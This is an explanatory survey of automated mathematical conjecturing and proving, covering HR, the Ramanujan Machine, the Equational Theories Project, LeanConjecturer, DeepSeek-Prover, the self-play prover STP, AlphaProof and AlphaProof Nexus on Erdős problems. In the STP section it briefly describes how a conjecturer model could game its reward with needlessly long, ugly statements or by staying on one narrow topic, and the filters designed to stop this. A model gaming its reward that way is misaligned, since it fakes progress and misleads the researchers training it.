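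Whenever a new table matched an old one exactly, HR conjectured that the two definitions were equivalent. An early example is that *a* \* *a* = *a* exactly when *a* is the identity, the element that leaves everything unchanged. HR split each conjecture into smaller implications and gave Otter about 10 seconds to prove each one. If Otter failed, MACE looked for a counterexample with one element, then two, and so on up to eight, with 10 seconds for each size.

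When HR had few examples in its tables, it conjectured that all groups are commutative. MACE refuted this with the smallest non-commutative group, which has six elements. HR then added that group to every table, so later conjectures had to hold for it too. HR added a new example only if it refuted a conjecture, so none was redundant. One example could refute many conjectures, and in one run a single algebra refuted 14 that had been open.

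Colton and colleagues ran the loop for two hours at a time on three sets of axioms, starting from the axioms alone. With HR's preference for interesting concepts switched on, the results were:

| Axioms | Theorems | Conjectures left open | Average proof length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 495 | 19 | 13.6 |
| Quasigroups | 192 | 80 | 4.5 |
| Robbins algebras | 173 | 73 | 28.1 |

Excluding the few refuted conjectures, HR ended up with a proof for 96% of its conjectures about groups and about 70% for the other two. These high yields partly reflect how easy the conjectures were. HR capped the complexity of its concepts so that Otter would have a chance of proving the conjectures, and it used only five of its eight operations because Otter handled whole numbers badly. One of the better theorems was that a group is commutative if every element is its own inverse. This is a standard first exercise,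 proved by noting that *ab* is its own inverse and that the inverse of *ab* is *ba*.

HR's preference for interesting concepts had mixed results. An exhaustive search found 665 theorems about groups, with slightly shorter proofs, while the search that used the preference found 495. For Robbins algebras, the preference more than doubled the average proof length. But HR measured interest partly by proof length, so this comparison tested it on something it was designed to increase. HR also scored open conjectures at zero for difficulty, which steered it away from them, and Colton and colleagues admitted that these were probably the most interesting. HR had few ways to make progress on a conjecture that its tools couldn't settle, and giving Otter and MACE more time did not help in proportion.

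HR's best-known result came from number theory, where it generated sequences of integers. One sequence consists of the numbers whose count of divisors is one of their divisors: 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24, 36 and so on. For example, 12 has six divisors, and 6 divides 12. The sequence was missing from the main online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and HR's makers believed it was new and named the numbers "refactorable". They later discovered that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990. AM's numbers with many divisors had also turned out to be already known. The only check for novelty in either case was what the program's makers knew or could look up.

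HR generated the conjecture that every refactorable number leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 8. Proving this and other conjectures led Colton to further results, such as that every odd refactorable number is a square. A refactorable number is divisible by its number of divisors, so an odd one must have an odd number of divisors. Only squares do, because the divisors of any other number come in pairs.

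### Agreement to many digits

The filter can also be a calculation. *The Ramanujan Machine* (2019), which *Nature* published in 2021, describes a search for new formulas for constants such as π and *e*. A formula of the kind it looks for is

*e*/(*e* − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …))).

Cutting the right-hand side off after one, two, three and four steps gives 3.8, 3.7857, 3.78453 and 3.784431, which approach the left-hand side's value of 3.784422 to six decimals. A program can find such formulas by making a long list of simple expressions in the constant and another of nested expressions like this one, called continued fractions, and looking for a number that occurs in both. It compares a few digits first, then computes the matches to many more.

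Suppose two lists each have a million entries, scattered at random over an interval of length 1. There are 10¹² pairs, and about one in 10¹⁰ agrees to ten decimal places by chance, so the search finds about 100 false matches. At 50 places the expected number is 10⁻³⁸, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

But the calculation assumes that the values are unrelated, and two expressions can be very close for a reason without being equal. For example, the sum of *e* to the power −*n*²/10¹⁰ over all integers *n*, divided by 10⁵ and then squared, agrees with π for more than 42 billion digits but is not equal to π. Its exact value is π multiplied by a number that exceeds 1 by about 4 times *e* to the power −π²·10¹⁰. A few lines of algebra reveal the difference, which no practical computation of digits would. A proof also explains why a formula holds, which often matters more than the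 formula.

So the output of the Ramanujan Machine is a list of conjectures. Mathematicians have since proved some of them.

### Twenty-two million implications

In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, which generated statements by plain enumeration and required a proof or refutation of each. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account.

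A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into a third, with no other requirement. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*. Up to renaming and swapping sides, there are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, the project asked whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. No program can decide such questions for arbitrary laws, just as none can decide provability in general.

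About 63% of the implications are false, and small examples refute most of them. For example, the operation on {0, 1} with 1 ◇ 1 = 0 and every other product equal to 1 is commutative, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 0 while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 1, so commutativity does not imply associativity. A magma that obeys *s* of the 4,694 laws refutes every implication from a law it obeys to a law it fails, which is *s*(4,694 − *s*) implications, or as many as 5.5 million. The project's programs checked all 4.3 billion operation tables with two to four elements in 165 hours of processor time, and 524 of the tables were enough to refute 96.3% of the false implications. The exhaustive search stopped at four elements because there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five.

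Simple arguments also prove many of the true implications. Any law of the form "*x* = something without *x*" forces all elements to be equal, and a magma with one element obeys every law, so such a law implies all the others. Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 allow only one element. Known implications also yield new ones when they are chained together or when the order of every product is reversed. As a result, only 10,657 of the 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof.

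Automated theorem provers could supply these. With suitable settings, a program called Prover9 can prove all of them, and with its default settings it takes at most a second for almost every law. Provers can have bugs, so the project's contributors didn't trust their results. They wrote programs that converted the proofs, especially those from a prover called Vampire, into Lean, which then checked them.

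People handled the cases these methods could not settle. Perhaps two dozen of the false implications needed delicate, one-off constructions. The hardest took several months to refute, and the formal proof that it is false has over 4,000 lines. More than fifty people contributed, many of them strangers to one another, and many informal proofs contained errors, so the project could hardly have worked without mechanical checking. The list was complete by 14 April 2025. A variant of the project for finite magmas left one question open, together with its mirror image.

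Language models contributed little. They helped write the code for displaying results and completed bits of Lean. ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that, after somebody verified it, settled every implication from one law. On the hard cases, the models suggested nothing that the participants hadn't already thought of. These were the public models of 2024 and early 2025, which are far weaker than today's. A small neural network, trained on some of the answers, predicted the rest with 99.7% accuracy. That error rate means about 66,000 mistakes over the whole collection, far more than the 362 implications still unsettled at the date of its training data.

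Lean checked 10,657 proofs and 586,925 refutations. Ordinary programs outside Lean derived the rest of the 22 million theorems by chaining and reversal, because checking each one separately in Lean would have taken too long. These steps are elementary, but Lean's kernel hasn't verified them. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026), which reuses the project's tools to study associative operations, assembles the chains of true implications between single laws inside Lean.

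The second detail is that a formal statement may not mean what its writer intended. Prover9 treats a variable with no explicit scope as ranging over the whole formula, which can silently change the meaning of a condition inside it. Contributors who left out the scope got what looked like proofs settling the one finite question that is still open, but Prover9 had correctly proved a different statement. The risk was small for the main results because a single command generated every law in Lean from a short description. Enumerated statements are easy to audit because they all have the same shape.

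Automating so early also had a drawback. Bolan and colleagues suspect that the provers settled some implications that had more interesting human proofs. In one case, though, participants worked out a theory of a law's structure before finite counterexamples made it unnecessary for its original purpose. If the counterexamples had come first, nobody would have found the theory.

### Forms fixed in advance

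In all these domains, producing candidates already took little computation. HR proved hundreds of theorems in two hours on the computers of its day, and the Equational Theories Project's 22 million questions come from a short enumeration. Extending the enumeration to laws with five operations would add 57,882 laws and bring the total to about 3.9 billion ordered pairs. These would be easy to list, but each would be another question about whether one equation implies another.

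The other programs had similar limits. Graffiti could only relate quantities that its user had supplied, and the Ramanujan Machine could only fill in templates. AM began with sets, but when a user told it to favour them over numbers, it stayed with elementary facts about finite sets and never reached infinite ones. Colton and colleagues found that HR had reinvented 9 of 20 definitions from a group theory textbook, which gives a rough measure of its limits. Of the other 11, 7 needed better handling of subgroups, and 4 involved concepts from outside group theory.

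Haase gives a general reason. If a program's rules combine at most two concepts at a time, 100 starting concepts yield about 10,000 combinations per rule, which a computer can list. To go further, the program must build on its own results. The number of possibilities then grows exponentially with each round, and the program needs rules that work on the new concepts. AM's rule for numbers failed at this point, and HR's fixed operations could continue only with definitions of the same kind. A language model has no such fixed grammar and can write a statement in any form found in its training text. This removes the limit, but also the uniformity that made the Equational Theories Project's statements so easy to check.

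## Experiments in which language models write new theorem statements

Researchers have two uses for the theorem statements that language models write. Some want discoveries, which have to be true, new and worth knowing. Others want exercises for training a prover and don't care about the statements afterwards, so these only have to teach the prover something.

### Variations on Mathlib files

Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, describe a system that takes a file from Mathlib and writes statements similar to the theorems in it. It works like this:

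1. An ordinary program copies the file's variable declarations and namespaces and adds a line that imports Mathlib. When a language model writes all of this itself, it often imports libraries that don't exist or cites invented lemmas.
2. OpenAI's model o3 reads the file and writes variations on its theorems, "as many as possible", without proofs.
3. Lean checks each statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. The statement is valid if the only complaint is the usual warning about `sorry`.
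4. The Lean command `exact?` searches for an existing theorem that proves the statement directly. If it finds none, the statement counts as novel.
5. The tactic `aesop`, which tries simplifications and standard rules automatically, attempts a proof. If it fails, the statement counts as non-trivial.
6. The valid and novel statements go into a new file, which becomes the source for the next round. The system stops after 15 rounds, or earlier if a round gives nothing new.

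The novelty check in step 4 also compares new statements with those from earlier rounds. The earlier statements are in the file with `sorry` in place of proofs, so Lean can use them as theorems. A special case of an earlier conjecture therefore counts as a repeat, even if nobody has proved that conjecture.

Starting from 40 Mathlib files, the system produced these numbers:

| Stage | Statements left | Share of the previous stage |
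|---|---|---|
| Written by o3 | 12,289 | |
| Valid in Lean | 10,950 | 89% |
| Novel | 4,130 | 38% |
| Non-trivial | 3,776 | 91% |

Thirty-one percent of the statements o3 wrote passed all the tests. The novelty check removed most of the rest, 6,820 statements, while `aesop` removed only 354.

Statements were easy to generate, and their number depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. One Mathlib file on commutators contains a single theorem. o3 wrote one variation on it, which was not valid, when the prompt lacked the phrase "as many as possible", and 412 when the phrase was included, of which 392 were valid and 108 non-trivial. When the experiment ended, 25 of the 40 files were still yielding new statements. Mathlib has about 6,000 files, so at the same rate the whole library would yield more than half a million statements.

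However, none of the tests checks whether a statement is true. Neither `exact?` nor `aesop` can prove a falsehood from correct theorems, so 2 + 2 = 5 would count as valid, novel and non-trivial the first time a model wrote it. HR passed its unproved conjectures to a counterexample finder, but LeanConjecturer has no such step, so Onda and colleagues had to rely on a prover to identify the true statements. The specialist model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 made 128 attempts at each of 192 generated conjectures about topology and proved 47 of them (24%). The other 145 may be false or just too hard for it.

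### What "novel" and "non-trivial" mean in practice

The theorems that the prover did establish show how far these labels are from a mathematician's use of the words. Many concern three notions from topology. The interior of a set is the largest open set inside it, and the closure is the set together with its limit points. On the real line, the interval [0, 1] has interior (0, 1), and the closure of (0, 1) is [0, 1]. A set is

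- semi-open if it lies inside the closure of its interior,
- pre-open if it lies inside the interior of its closure,
- alpha-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior.

The interval [0, 1] is semi-open but not alpha-open, because the interior of the closure of its interior is (0, 1), which leaves out 0 and 1. The rational numbers are pre-open, because their closure is the whole line, but not semi-open, because their interior is empty.

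One of the better theorems is that the closure of a pre-open set is semi-open. A pre-open set *A* lies inside the interior of its closure, and taking closures on both sides proves the theorem in one step. Another theorem is that the empty set is pre-open. A third states that if *A* and *B* are pre-open, then the interior of *A* ∪ *B* lies inside the interior of the closure of *A* ∪ *B*. But every set lies inside its own closure, so the conclusion is true of any two sets and the hypotheses are unnecessary. Lean accepts such a theorem, but a mathematician would remove the hypotheses and then probably discard the theorem.

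In these experiments, "novel" means that no single theorem in one version of Mathlib, or among the system's own earlier statements, directly proves the new one. Mathlib contains only part of published mathematics, so a result published decades ago can count as novel. A known result can also count as novel if the search doesn't match its form, as can an easy consequence of two library theorems. For AM and HR, judging novelty depended on what their makers could look up. The `exact?` command automates this search, but only within Mathlib.

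"Non-trivial" here means that one tactic, `aesop`, failed to prove the statement. What `aesop` can prove depends on the rules people have given it, so a library update can make a non-trivial statement trivial. Mathematicians call a theorem trivial if its proof needs no idea, so they would still call a two-line exercise trivial if `aesop` failed to prove it.

These tests help remove repeats before a prover spends compute on them. A figure such as 3,776 non-trivial conjectures therefore counts the statements left for the prover, and the number of theorems among them is unknown.

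### Putting proved theorems back into the prompt

*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda et al., 2025) presents the Conjecturing-Proving Loop, which combines conjecture generation with a prover and a growing library. o3 reads the library and writes conjectures, which the prompt says "do not need to be true". Lean checks their syntax and uses `exact?` to compare them with Mathlib, the library and the other new conjectures. o3 then makes up to 16 attempts to prove each conjecture that passes, and receives Lean's error message after each failure. Proved theorems are added to the library with their proofs, and the updated library is included in the prompts for both conjecturing and proving in the next round.

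Kasaura and colleagues tested whether the loop could rediscover a known theorem. They started the library with the three definitions above under the meaningless names P1, P2 and P3, so that o3 could not recall facts about them. The target was Olav Njåstad's 1965 theorem that the intersection of two alpha-open sets is alpha-open. The similar claim about semi-open sets is false. The intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2] are both semi-open, but their intersection is the single point 1, which has an empty interior.

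The loop's proof differs from Njåstad's and goes roughly as follows. Let *U* be the interior of the closure of the interior of *A*, and let *V* be the same for *B*. Take a point *y* in both *U* and *V*, and any open set *W* around it. Since *y* is in the closure of the interior of *A*, the open set *W* ∩ *V* contains a point *a* of that interior. Since *a* is in *V*, it is in the closure of the interior of *B*, so *W* ∩ (interior of *A*) contains a point of the interior of *B*. That point is in both *W* and the interior of *A* ∩ *B*, so *y* is in the closure of the interior of *A* ∩ *B*. This holds for every *y* in the open set *U* ∩ *V*, which contains *A* ∩ *B*, and the theorem follows.

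For comparison, a simpler loop had o3 write each statement together with its proof. Both loops ran 20 times with a budget of 14 million tokens per run. The simpler loop produced 328 theorems per run on average and never found the target. The Conjecturing-Proving Loop averaged 106 theorems per run but found the target in 5 of its 20 runs. If the two loops were equally likely to find the target, a difference this large in their success rates would arise by chance about 2.4% of the time.

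Kasaura and colleagues explain the result with a simple probability model. In it, o3 proposes a statement with probability *s*, and each attempt to prove it succeeds with probability *p*. If o3 writes the statement and proof together, the theorem appears in proportion to *sp*, so easy theorems dominate. If the system instead fixes a statement and tries up to *k* times to prove it, the theorem appears in proportion to *s*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ), which favours easy theorems much less.

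For example, suppose half of the proposed statements are easy, with *p* = 50%, and half are hard, with *p* = 1%. In 1,000 attempts, the simple method gives about 250 easy theorems and 5 hard ones. With up to 16 attempts per statement, 1,000 attempts cover only about 119 statements and give about 59 easy theorems and 9 hard ones. The total falls by nearly three quarters but the number of hard theorems almost doubles, so counting theorems would rank the two methods in the wrong order.

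Since the loop differs from the baseline in two ways, Kasaura and colleagues ran further experiments to separate them:

- To isolate the effect of fixing the statement first, they ran both methods with only the definitions in the prompt. The Conjecturing-Proving Loop still produced longer proofs, but neither method found the target.
- To isolate the effect of the library, they had o3 prove all 2,123 theorems from the 20 runs again. It proved 99% of them with the earlier theorems in the prompt and 91% with only the definitions.
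- They also had o3 attempt the target 80 times with the libraries from the five successful runs, and 80 times without a library. It succeeded 7 times with a library and never without one.

The last two comparisons probably favour the library somewhat, because o3 had already proved all 2,123 theorems with the library's help, and the five libraries came from runs in which the library had already led to success. Still, 7 out of 80 against none is hard to explain by luck alone. The new proof did not cite any theorem from the library, so the library seems to have helped by showing methods that work in Lean. When asked for a proof in English, o3 wrongly answered that the theorem was false all 16 times. The older GPT-4o did the same 10 times and gave a wrong proof the other 6 times.

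The effect may be smaller for stronger models. Kasaura and colleagues did not use GPT-5 because it performed too well on these notions from the start.

The experiment also gives little evidence of whether the loop can recognise a good theorem. People chose the target in advance and then checked whether it was in the library. The 1965 theorem was one of about a hundred entries, and nothing marked it as the important one.

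### What other conjecturing systems report

Jansari, Toxtli Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Scientific Discovery Using Large Language Models*, reviewed 32 studies published up to the end of 2025. They conclude that the great majority of statements from automated systems are trivial, redundant or tautological, and that picking out the good ones is still difficult. They also report that checking candidates is now slower than generating them.

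The LeanNavigator system made 4.7 million Lean theorems by exploring the intermediate states of existing Mathlib proofs. Another system made 260,000 theorems about combinatorial identities. A third, TongGeometry, enumerated over 6.7 billion geometry theorems that involve auxiliary constructions. Ten of its problems were submitted to major olympiads, and three appeared in official competitions. This is a good result with human judges, but it measures the quality of the final selection, not of the typical theorem among the 6.7 billion.

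In Lemmanaid, a language model writes the outline of a lemma with blanks in it, and a symbolic program fills in the blanks. Its score is the share of human-written lemmas in the libraries of the proof assistant Isabelle that it rediscovers, rather than the number of lemmas it generates. It found between 29% and 39.5% of them, depending on the library, which was more than a language model found without the symbolic program. Rediscovery is a stricter test than `exact?`, because somebody once thought each of these lemmas worth writing down, but it doesn't count valuable new lemmas.

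### Why a verifier can train a prover

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Most writing has to be scored by a person or another model, but Lean can score a formal proof, giving 1 if its kernel accepts the proof and 0 if not. A formal statement can therefore be used as a training task even if nobody has written a proof of it.

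This makes statements the scarce resource, and their difficulty matters as much as their number. The useful statements are those the model can prove only some of the time. If every attempt at a statement fails, all the scores are 0 and the model can't learn which attempts were better; if every attempt succeeds, it has nothing left to learn from that statement.

The simplest training method of this kind is expert iteration. The model tries to prove many statements, trains on the proofs that the verifier accepts, and then tries the statements again. In 2022 Polu, Han and colleagues used it with a curriculum of formal statements, some produced by a hand-written generator. The usual benchmark is miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems with 244 in its test set. According to figures collected in *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the 2022 system solved 29.6% of the test set,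 compared with 24.6% for an earlier system of the same size with the same search budget.

### Eight million proofs from competition problems

For DeepSeek-Prover, Xin and colleagues collected 869,659 school and undergraduate problems from the internet and used a model to translate them into Lean statements. They then passed the translations through two filters.

In one experiment, the model graded each statement from "excellent" to "poor", and those in the bottom two grades were dropped. The criteria included relevance to current research and "interdisciplinary potential", which are odd criteria for competition problems, but the grades agreed well with people's impressions.

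The other filter checked for contradictory hypotheses. One translation assumed that a certain 3 × 3 determinant has the same value *D* for all non-zero numbers *a*, *b* and *c* in its top row, and concluded that *D*² = 154. The determinant is −*a* + 25*b* − 11*c*, which equals 13 if all three numbers are 1, and 12 if *a* is 2 instead. No *D* satisfies the hypothesis, and anything follows from a false hypothesis, so the theorem is provable but worthless. To catch such cases, the model tried to prove `False` from the hypotheses alone, and statements were removed if it succeeded. A failed attempt doesn't show that the hypotheses are consistent, so some contradictions may have remained.

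This left 712,073 statements, and Xin and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of them were still incorrect. To avoid wasting the prover's whole budget on a false statement, they had the model try to prove each statement and its negation at the same time, stopping as soon as either proof succeeded. They also added the proofs of negations to the training data. After several rounds of translating, proving and training, they had about eight million statements with proofs.

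These are the shares of the miniF2F test set that the model solved with 128 attempts per problem, after training on different data:

| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 27.5% |
| Theorems that people wrote in Mathlib | 31.2% |
| Translated statements with low grades | 38.1% |
| Translated statements with high grades | 42.6% |

The difference between the last two rows isolates the effect of the grading, because the two sets were the same size. The comparison with Mathlib is harder to interpret, because the translated data had 13 times as many tokens and its problems were much more like those in the test.

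Adding training examples had diminishing returns. In a separate comparison, the model solved 37.7% of the test problems after training on 100,000 examples and 40.2% after training on all eight million. Repeating the cycle helped more, raising the score from 34.0% to 46.3% over four further rounds. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has since reached 88.9% on the same benchmark.

### A conjecturer that aims at the prover's limit

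Expert iteration on a fixed collection of statements eventually stalls, because the model has learned from everything it can prove and almost never proves anything else. Dong and Ma measured this in *STP* (2025) with a model that had solved about 11.4% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of some 89,000 competition-style statements. Of 2.5 million further attempts at the unsolved statements, 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000.

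The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) generates its own exercises, using one model as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and one lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement directly in Lean. The prover splits its effort between these new conjectures and unsolved statements from an existing collection. Each role then trains on the other's results.

The conjecturer trains on a conjecture only if it meets these conditions:

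- The prover succeeded at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. With 32 attempts, for instance, this means between 1 and 8 successes.
- The successful proof used the lemma that the conjecturer received.
- The proof was not too short compared with the statement. The system drops the lowest 20% of the remaining conjectures by this ratio, since a model could otherwise earn its reward by writing long and ugly statements that are hard only because they are complicated.

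The first condition ensures that a false conjecture is never rewarded, because Lean will not accept a proof of it. It also makes the exercises harder as the prover improves, since a conjecture that was once difficult soon exceeds the one-quarter limit. The last condition uses the proof-to-statement ratio, which is mediocre at picking out interesting theorems in Mathlib but here only has to remove the worst cases.

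A conjecturer could still maximise this reward while staying on one narrow topic. To prevent that, Dong and Ma give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unsolved statements of the collection, and they limit how often the same lemma can serve as a seed. The prover trains on correct proofs of statements it solves less than half the time. Shorter proofs get more weight, and in Lean, so do proofs that check quickly. In early trials without the preference for quick checking, checking the proofs took twice as long as generating them.

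Self-play is best known from games such as Go, where the two sides compete. In theorem proving, the roles cooperate, and *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) notes that most existing theory covers only competitive self-play.

In Lean, STP generated about 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It solved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with about 13% for the previous best result from expert iteration. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the final model solved 65.0% of the miniF2F test set but only 8 of 644 problems from the Putnam, a hard university competition.

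The comparison with 13% mixes the effect of the conjecturer with the effects of a different starting model and budget. In a cleaner experiment in Isabelle, Dong and Ma continued from several points in the model's training with STP, with expert iteration, or by sampling more proofs without any training. STP improved fastest per proof generated. Since the three methods started from the same points, this isolates the benefit of the new conjectures.

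The reason seems to be that the prover had more successes to learn from. It proved at least 47% of the generated conjectures, whereas 131 correct proofs can settle at most 131 of the roughly 79,000 unsolved statements, or less than 0.2%. The figure of one in 19,000 is not directly comparable with 47% because it is a share of attempts rather than of statements.

Exercises that don't adapt to the prover gave a smaller gain. Onda and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the 192 topology conjectures mentioned earlier, later adding 121 more. Its success rate per attempt on the original 192 rose from 9% to 22%, but the number of conjectures it proved rose only from 47 to 50, so it had mostly become more reliable on conjectures it could already prove. Of 14 conjectures about alpha-open sets that were not in the training data, it proved 9 both before and after training.

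### AlphaProof and variants of one problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used generated statements both to train a general prover and to work on a single hard problem. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that a version of the Gemini model translated about a million informal problems into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the paper in *Nature*, reports 80 million formal statements. If both figures refer to the same collection, that is about 80 formal versions of each problem.

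AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A move is a step in a Lean proof, and the system wins when Lean accepts the finished proof. For each statement, it looks for a proof or a disproof, and the model trains on every success so that it can handle harder statements.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof also trained during the contest. It generated variations on a contest problem, tried to prove them, and learned from the successes until it could solve the original. According to *alphaproof and the imo*, a blog post that draws on a talk by AlphaProof researcher Thomas Hubert, this learning applied only to that problem, and Hubert suggested that the extra training was crucial.

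One of the problems shows why variants can help. It asks for which positive whole numbers *a* and *b* the greatest common divisor of *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a* is the same for all large enough *n*. The only answer is *a* = *b* = 1. An easy variant, made up here for illustration, adds the condition *a* = *b*. Both numbers are then *aⁿ* + *a*, which keeps growing unless *a* = 1. Another variant, a little harder, could set *b* = 1. Each variant the system proves gives it a training example close to the original problem, which it may never have managed to prove. This applies STP's idea to a single problem.

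AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. We can't tell from the contest result how much the variants contributed, because AlphaProof also had days of search and a model trained on millions of other problems.

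When a problem asked for an answer and not only a proof, Gemini proposed on the order of a hundred candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Lean could rule out the wrong answers, so Gemini's list only had to include the right one.

### Mistranslated statements as exercises

A mistranslated statement can be good training data, though it is useless as a discovery. The reward depends only on whether the proof matches the formal statement, so a prover can learn a technique from a theorem that nobody meant to state. If the mistranslation is false, the prover can learn from proving its negation. AlphaProof trained on imperfect translations because it mainly needed a large supply of problems in Lean.

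Some mistranslations make poor exercises. Xin and colleagues present as faithful a translation of this form: there is a number *k* such that, if *f*(*k*) has a certain value, then there is a number *m* such that, if *F*(*m*) has that value, then *m* = *k*. Choosing *m* to be *k* proves this, whatever *f* and *F* are. The original problem states that numbers with these values exist, but the Lean version doesn't. The theorem would be embarrassing as a discovery, but it does little harm as one of eight million training examples. A training set full of such theorems would teach a prover very little, though STP's rule of ignoring whatever the prover solves too often would remove most of them.

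DeepMind trained AlphaProof on machine translations that included errors, but people translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, because a proof of the wrong statement would have earned no points. One combinatorics problem, about a snail avoiding monsters on a grid, apparently took the team more than a day to state in Lean, and AlphaProof did not solve it.

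## Trials on open problems with a verifier in the loop

When people supply the statements and the model only has to find proofs, a trial can report exactly what fraction of the problems it solved, as long as it also reports its failures. Many announcements of AI proofs omit the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements a numerator without a denominator, because readers can't tell how many problems the system tried.

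### AlphaProof Nexus

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists over 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Volunteers have translated some of them into Lean for Formal Conjectures, an open collection that Google DeepMind maintains. In early February 2026 the collection contained 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and DeepMind ran a system called AlphaProof Nexus on all of them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system settled nine (2.5%), for a few hundred dollars per problem.

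That cost doesn't include the search for problems the system could solve. If every attempt cost $300, 353 attempts would cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per accepted result.

The system starts from a Lean file with `sorry` in place of the proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues built four versions of it:

- The basic agent runs several copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, which work independently. Each copy edits the file, and Lean compiles it after every edit and returns any errors. If a session ends without a complete proof, the model adds a comment about what it learned and starts a new session from the same file.
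- The second agent can also send gaps in the proof to AlphaProof, DeepMind's Olympiad prover. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A disproof is useful because it shows the model that its plan cannot work.
- The third agent stores partial proofs in a shared database, so one copy can continue another's work.
- The full agent has both AlphaProof and the database.

DeepMind used the full agent for the 353 problems, because simpler agents were doing poorly on competition problems when the team planned the run.

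The database needs a way to choose which partial proof to continue, and Lean reports only whether a proof compiles and whether it is complete. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore compares up to seven partial proofs at a time and ranks them by clarity, plausibility and novelty. The system turns the rankings into ratings like those of chess players. Among the 64 highest-rated proofs, it continues the one with the largest value of

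*q* + 0.2√*V* / (*v* + 1),

where *q* is the rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, *v* is the number of times the system has already chosen this proof, and *V* is the total number of choices among the 64. When *V* is 100, a proof that the system has never chosen scores at least 2, and one that it has chosen nine times scores at most 1.2, so new proofs get a turn. These ratings are opinions, but a bad one can only waste compute. The system accepts a finished proof only if a separate checker, SafeVerify, confirms that it proves the original statement without extra axioms.

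The full agent solved Problem 125, for example, which had been open since 1996. Let *A* be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), and let *B* be the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question was whether the sums of a member of *A* and a member of *B* make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to *N*, however large *N* is. The agent proved that they don't.

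We can find a power of 3 and a power of 4 whose ratio is as close to 1 as we like. Call them 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ, and let *M* be their approximate size. A member of *A* is 3ᵏ times another member of *A*, plus a remainder from its last *k* digits. That remainder is at most 11…1 in base 3, or about *M*/2. Similarly, a member of *B* is 4ᵐ times another member of *B*, plus a remainder of at most about *M*/3. A sum is therefore about *M* times a smaller sum, plus a remainder of at most about 5*M*/6. If we cut the number line into blocks of length *M*, only blocks whose number is itself a sum contain any sums, and the sums fill at most about five sixths of each. The share of sums up to *MN* is therefore at most about five sixths of the share up to *N*. Repeating the step with larger and larger powers pushes the share towards zero.

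Adamczewski and Bloom count seven numbered problems among the nine settled statements, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of them. In Problem 138, for example, it proved only a variant. The problem concerns the van der Waerden number *W*(*k*), the smallest *N* for which every colouring of 1 to *N* in two colours has *k* evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. Erdős's main question is whether *W*(*k*) eventually outgrows 10ᵏ, 100ᵏ and every other fixed number raised to the power *k*. The agent proved that the gap between *W*(*k*) and *W*(*k* + 1) grows without limit, which Erdős had also asked about. That would be true even if *W*(*k*) were only *k*², and the main question is still open.

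### Comparing the basic and full agents

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried all four agents on the nine solved statements, and the basic agent solved all nine. On the six statements compared in detail, the full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on problems 125 and 138, and about half as cost-efficient on the other four.

The savings on the two hardest problems suggest that sharing partial proofs and calling AlphaProof can lower the cost when a proof is difficult to find. But two problems are little evidence, costs varied a lot between runs, and the full agent made only ten attempts at each problem, too few to estimate the error. The comparison also covered only the nine statements the full agent had proved, so it can't show whether the basic agent would have solved any of the other 344.

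The choice of language model mattered more. The basic agent solved none of the nine problems when it used the smaller Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and AlphaProof on its own also solved none.

Later work suggests that the full agent's advantage is temporary. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple loop built at Meta. The model edits a Lean file, using tools to search Mathlib and test proof fragments, then submits the file to a checker. If the checker rejects it, a model condenses the session into notes and the work continues. On five open Erdős problems, this loop did at least as well as the full agent at no greater cost, using the same language model as AlphaProof Nexus.

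They also found that extending one attempt could be cheaper than starting again. Li and Li, by contrast, found that two small models gained nothing from revising failed proofs, but h1 gives a much stronger model far more time. Some of its accepted attempts went through more than a thousand rounds of notes or ran for up to 95 hours.

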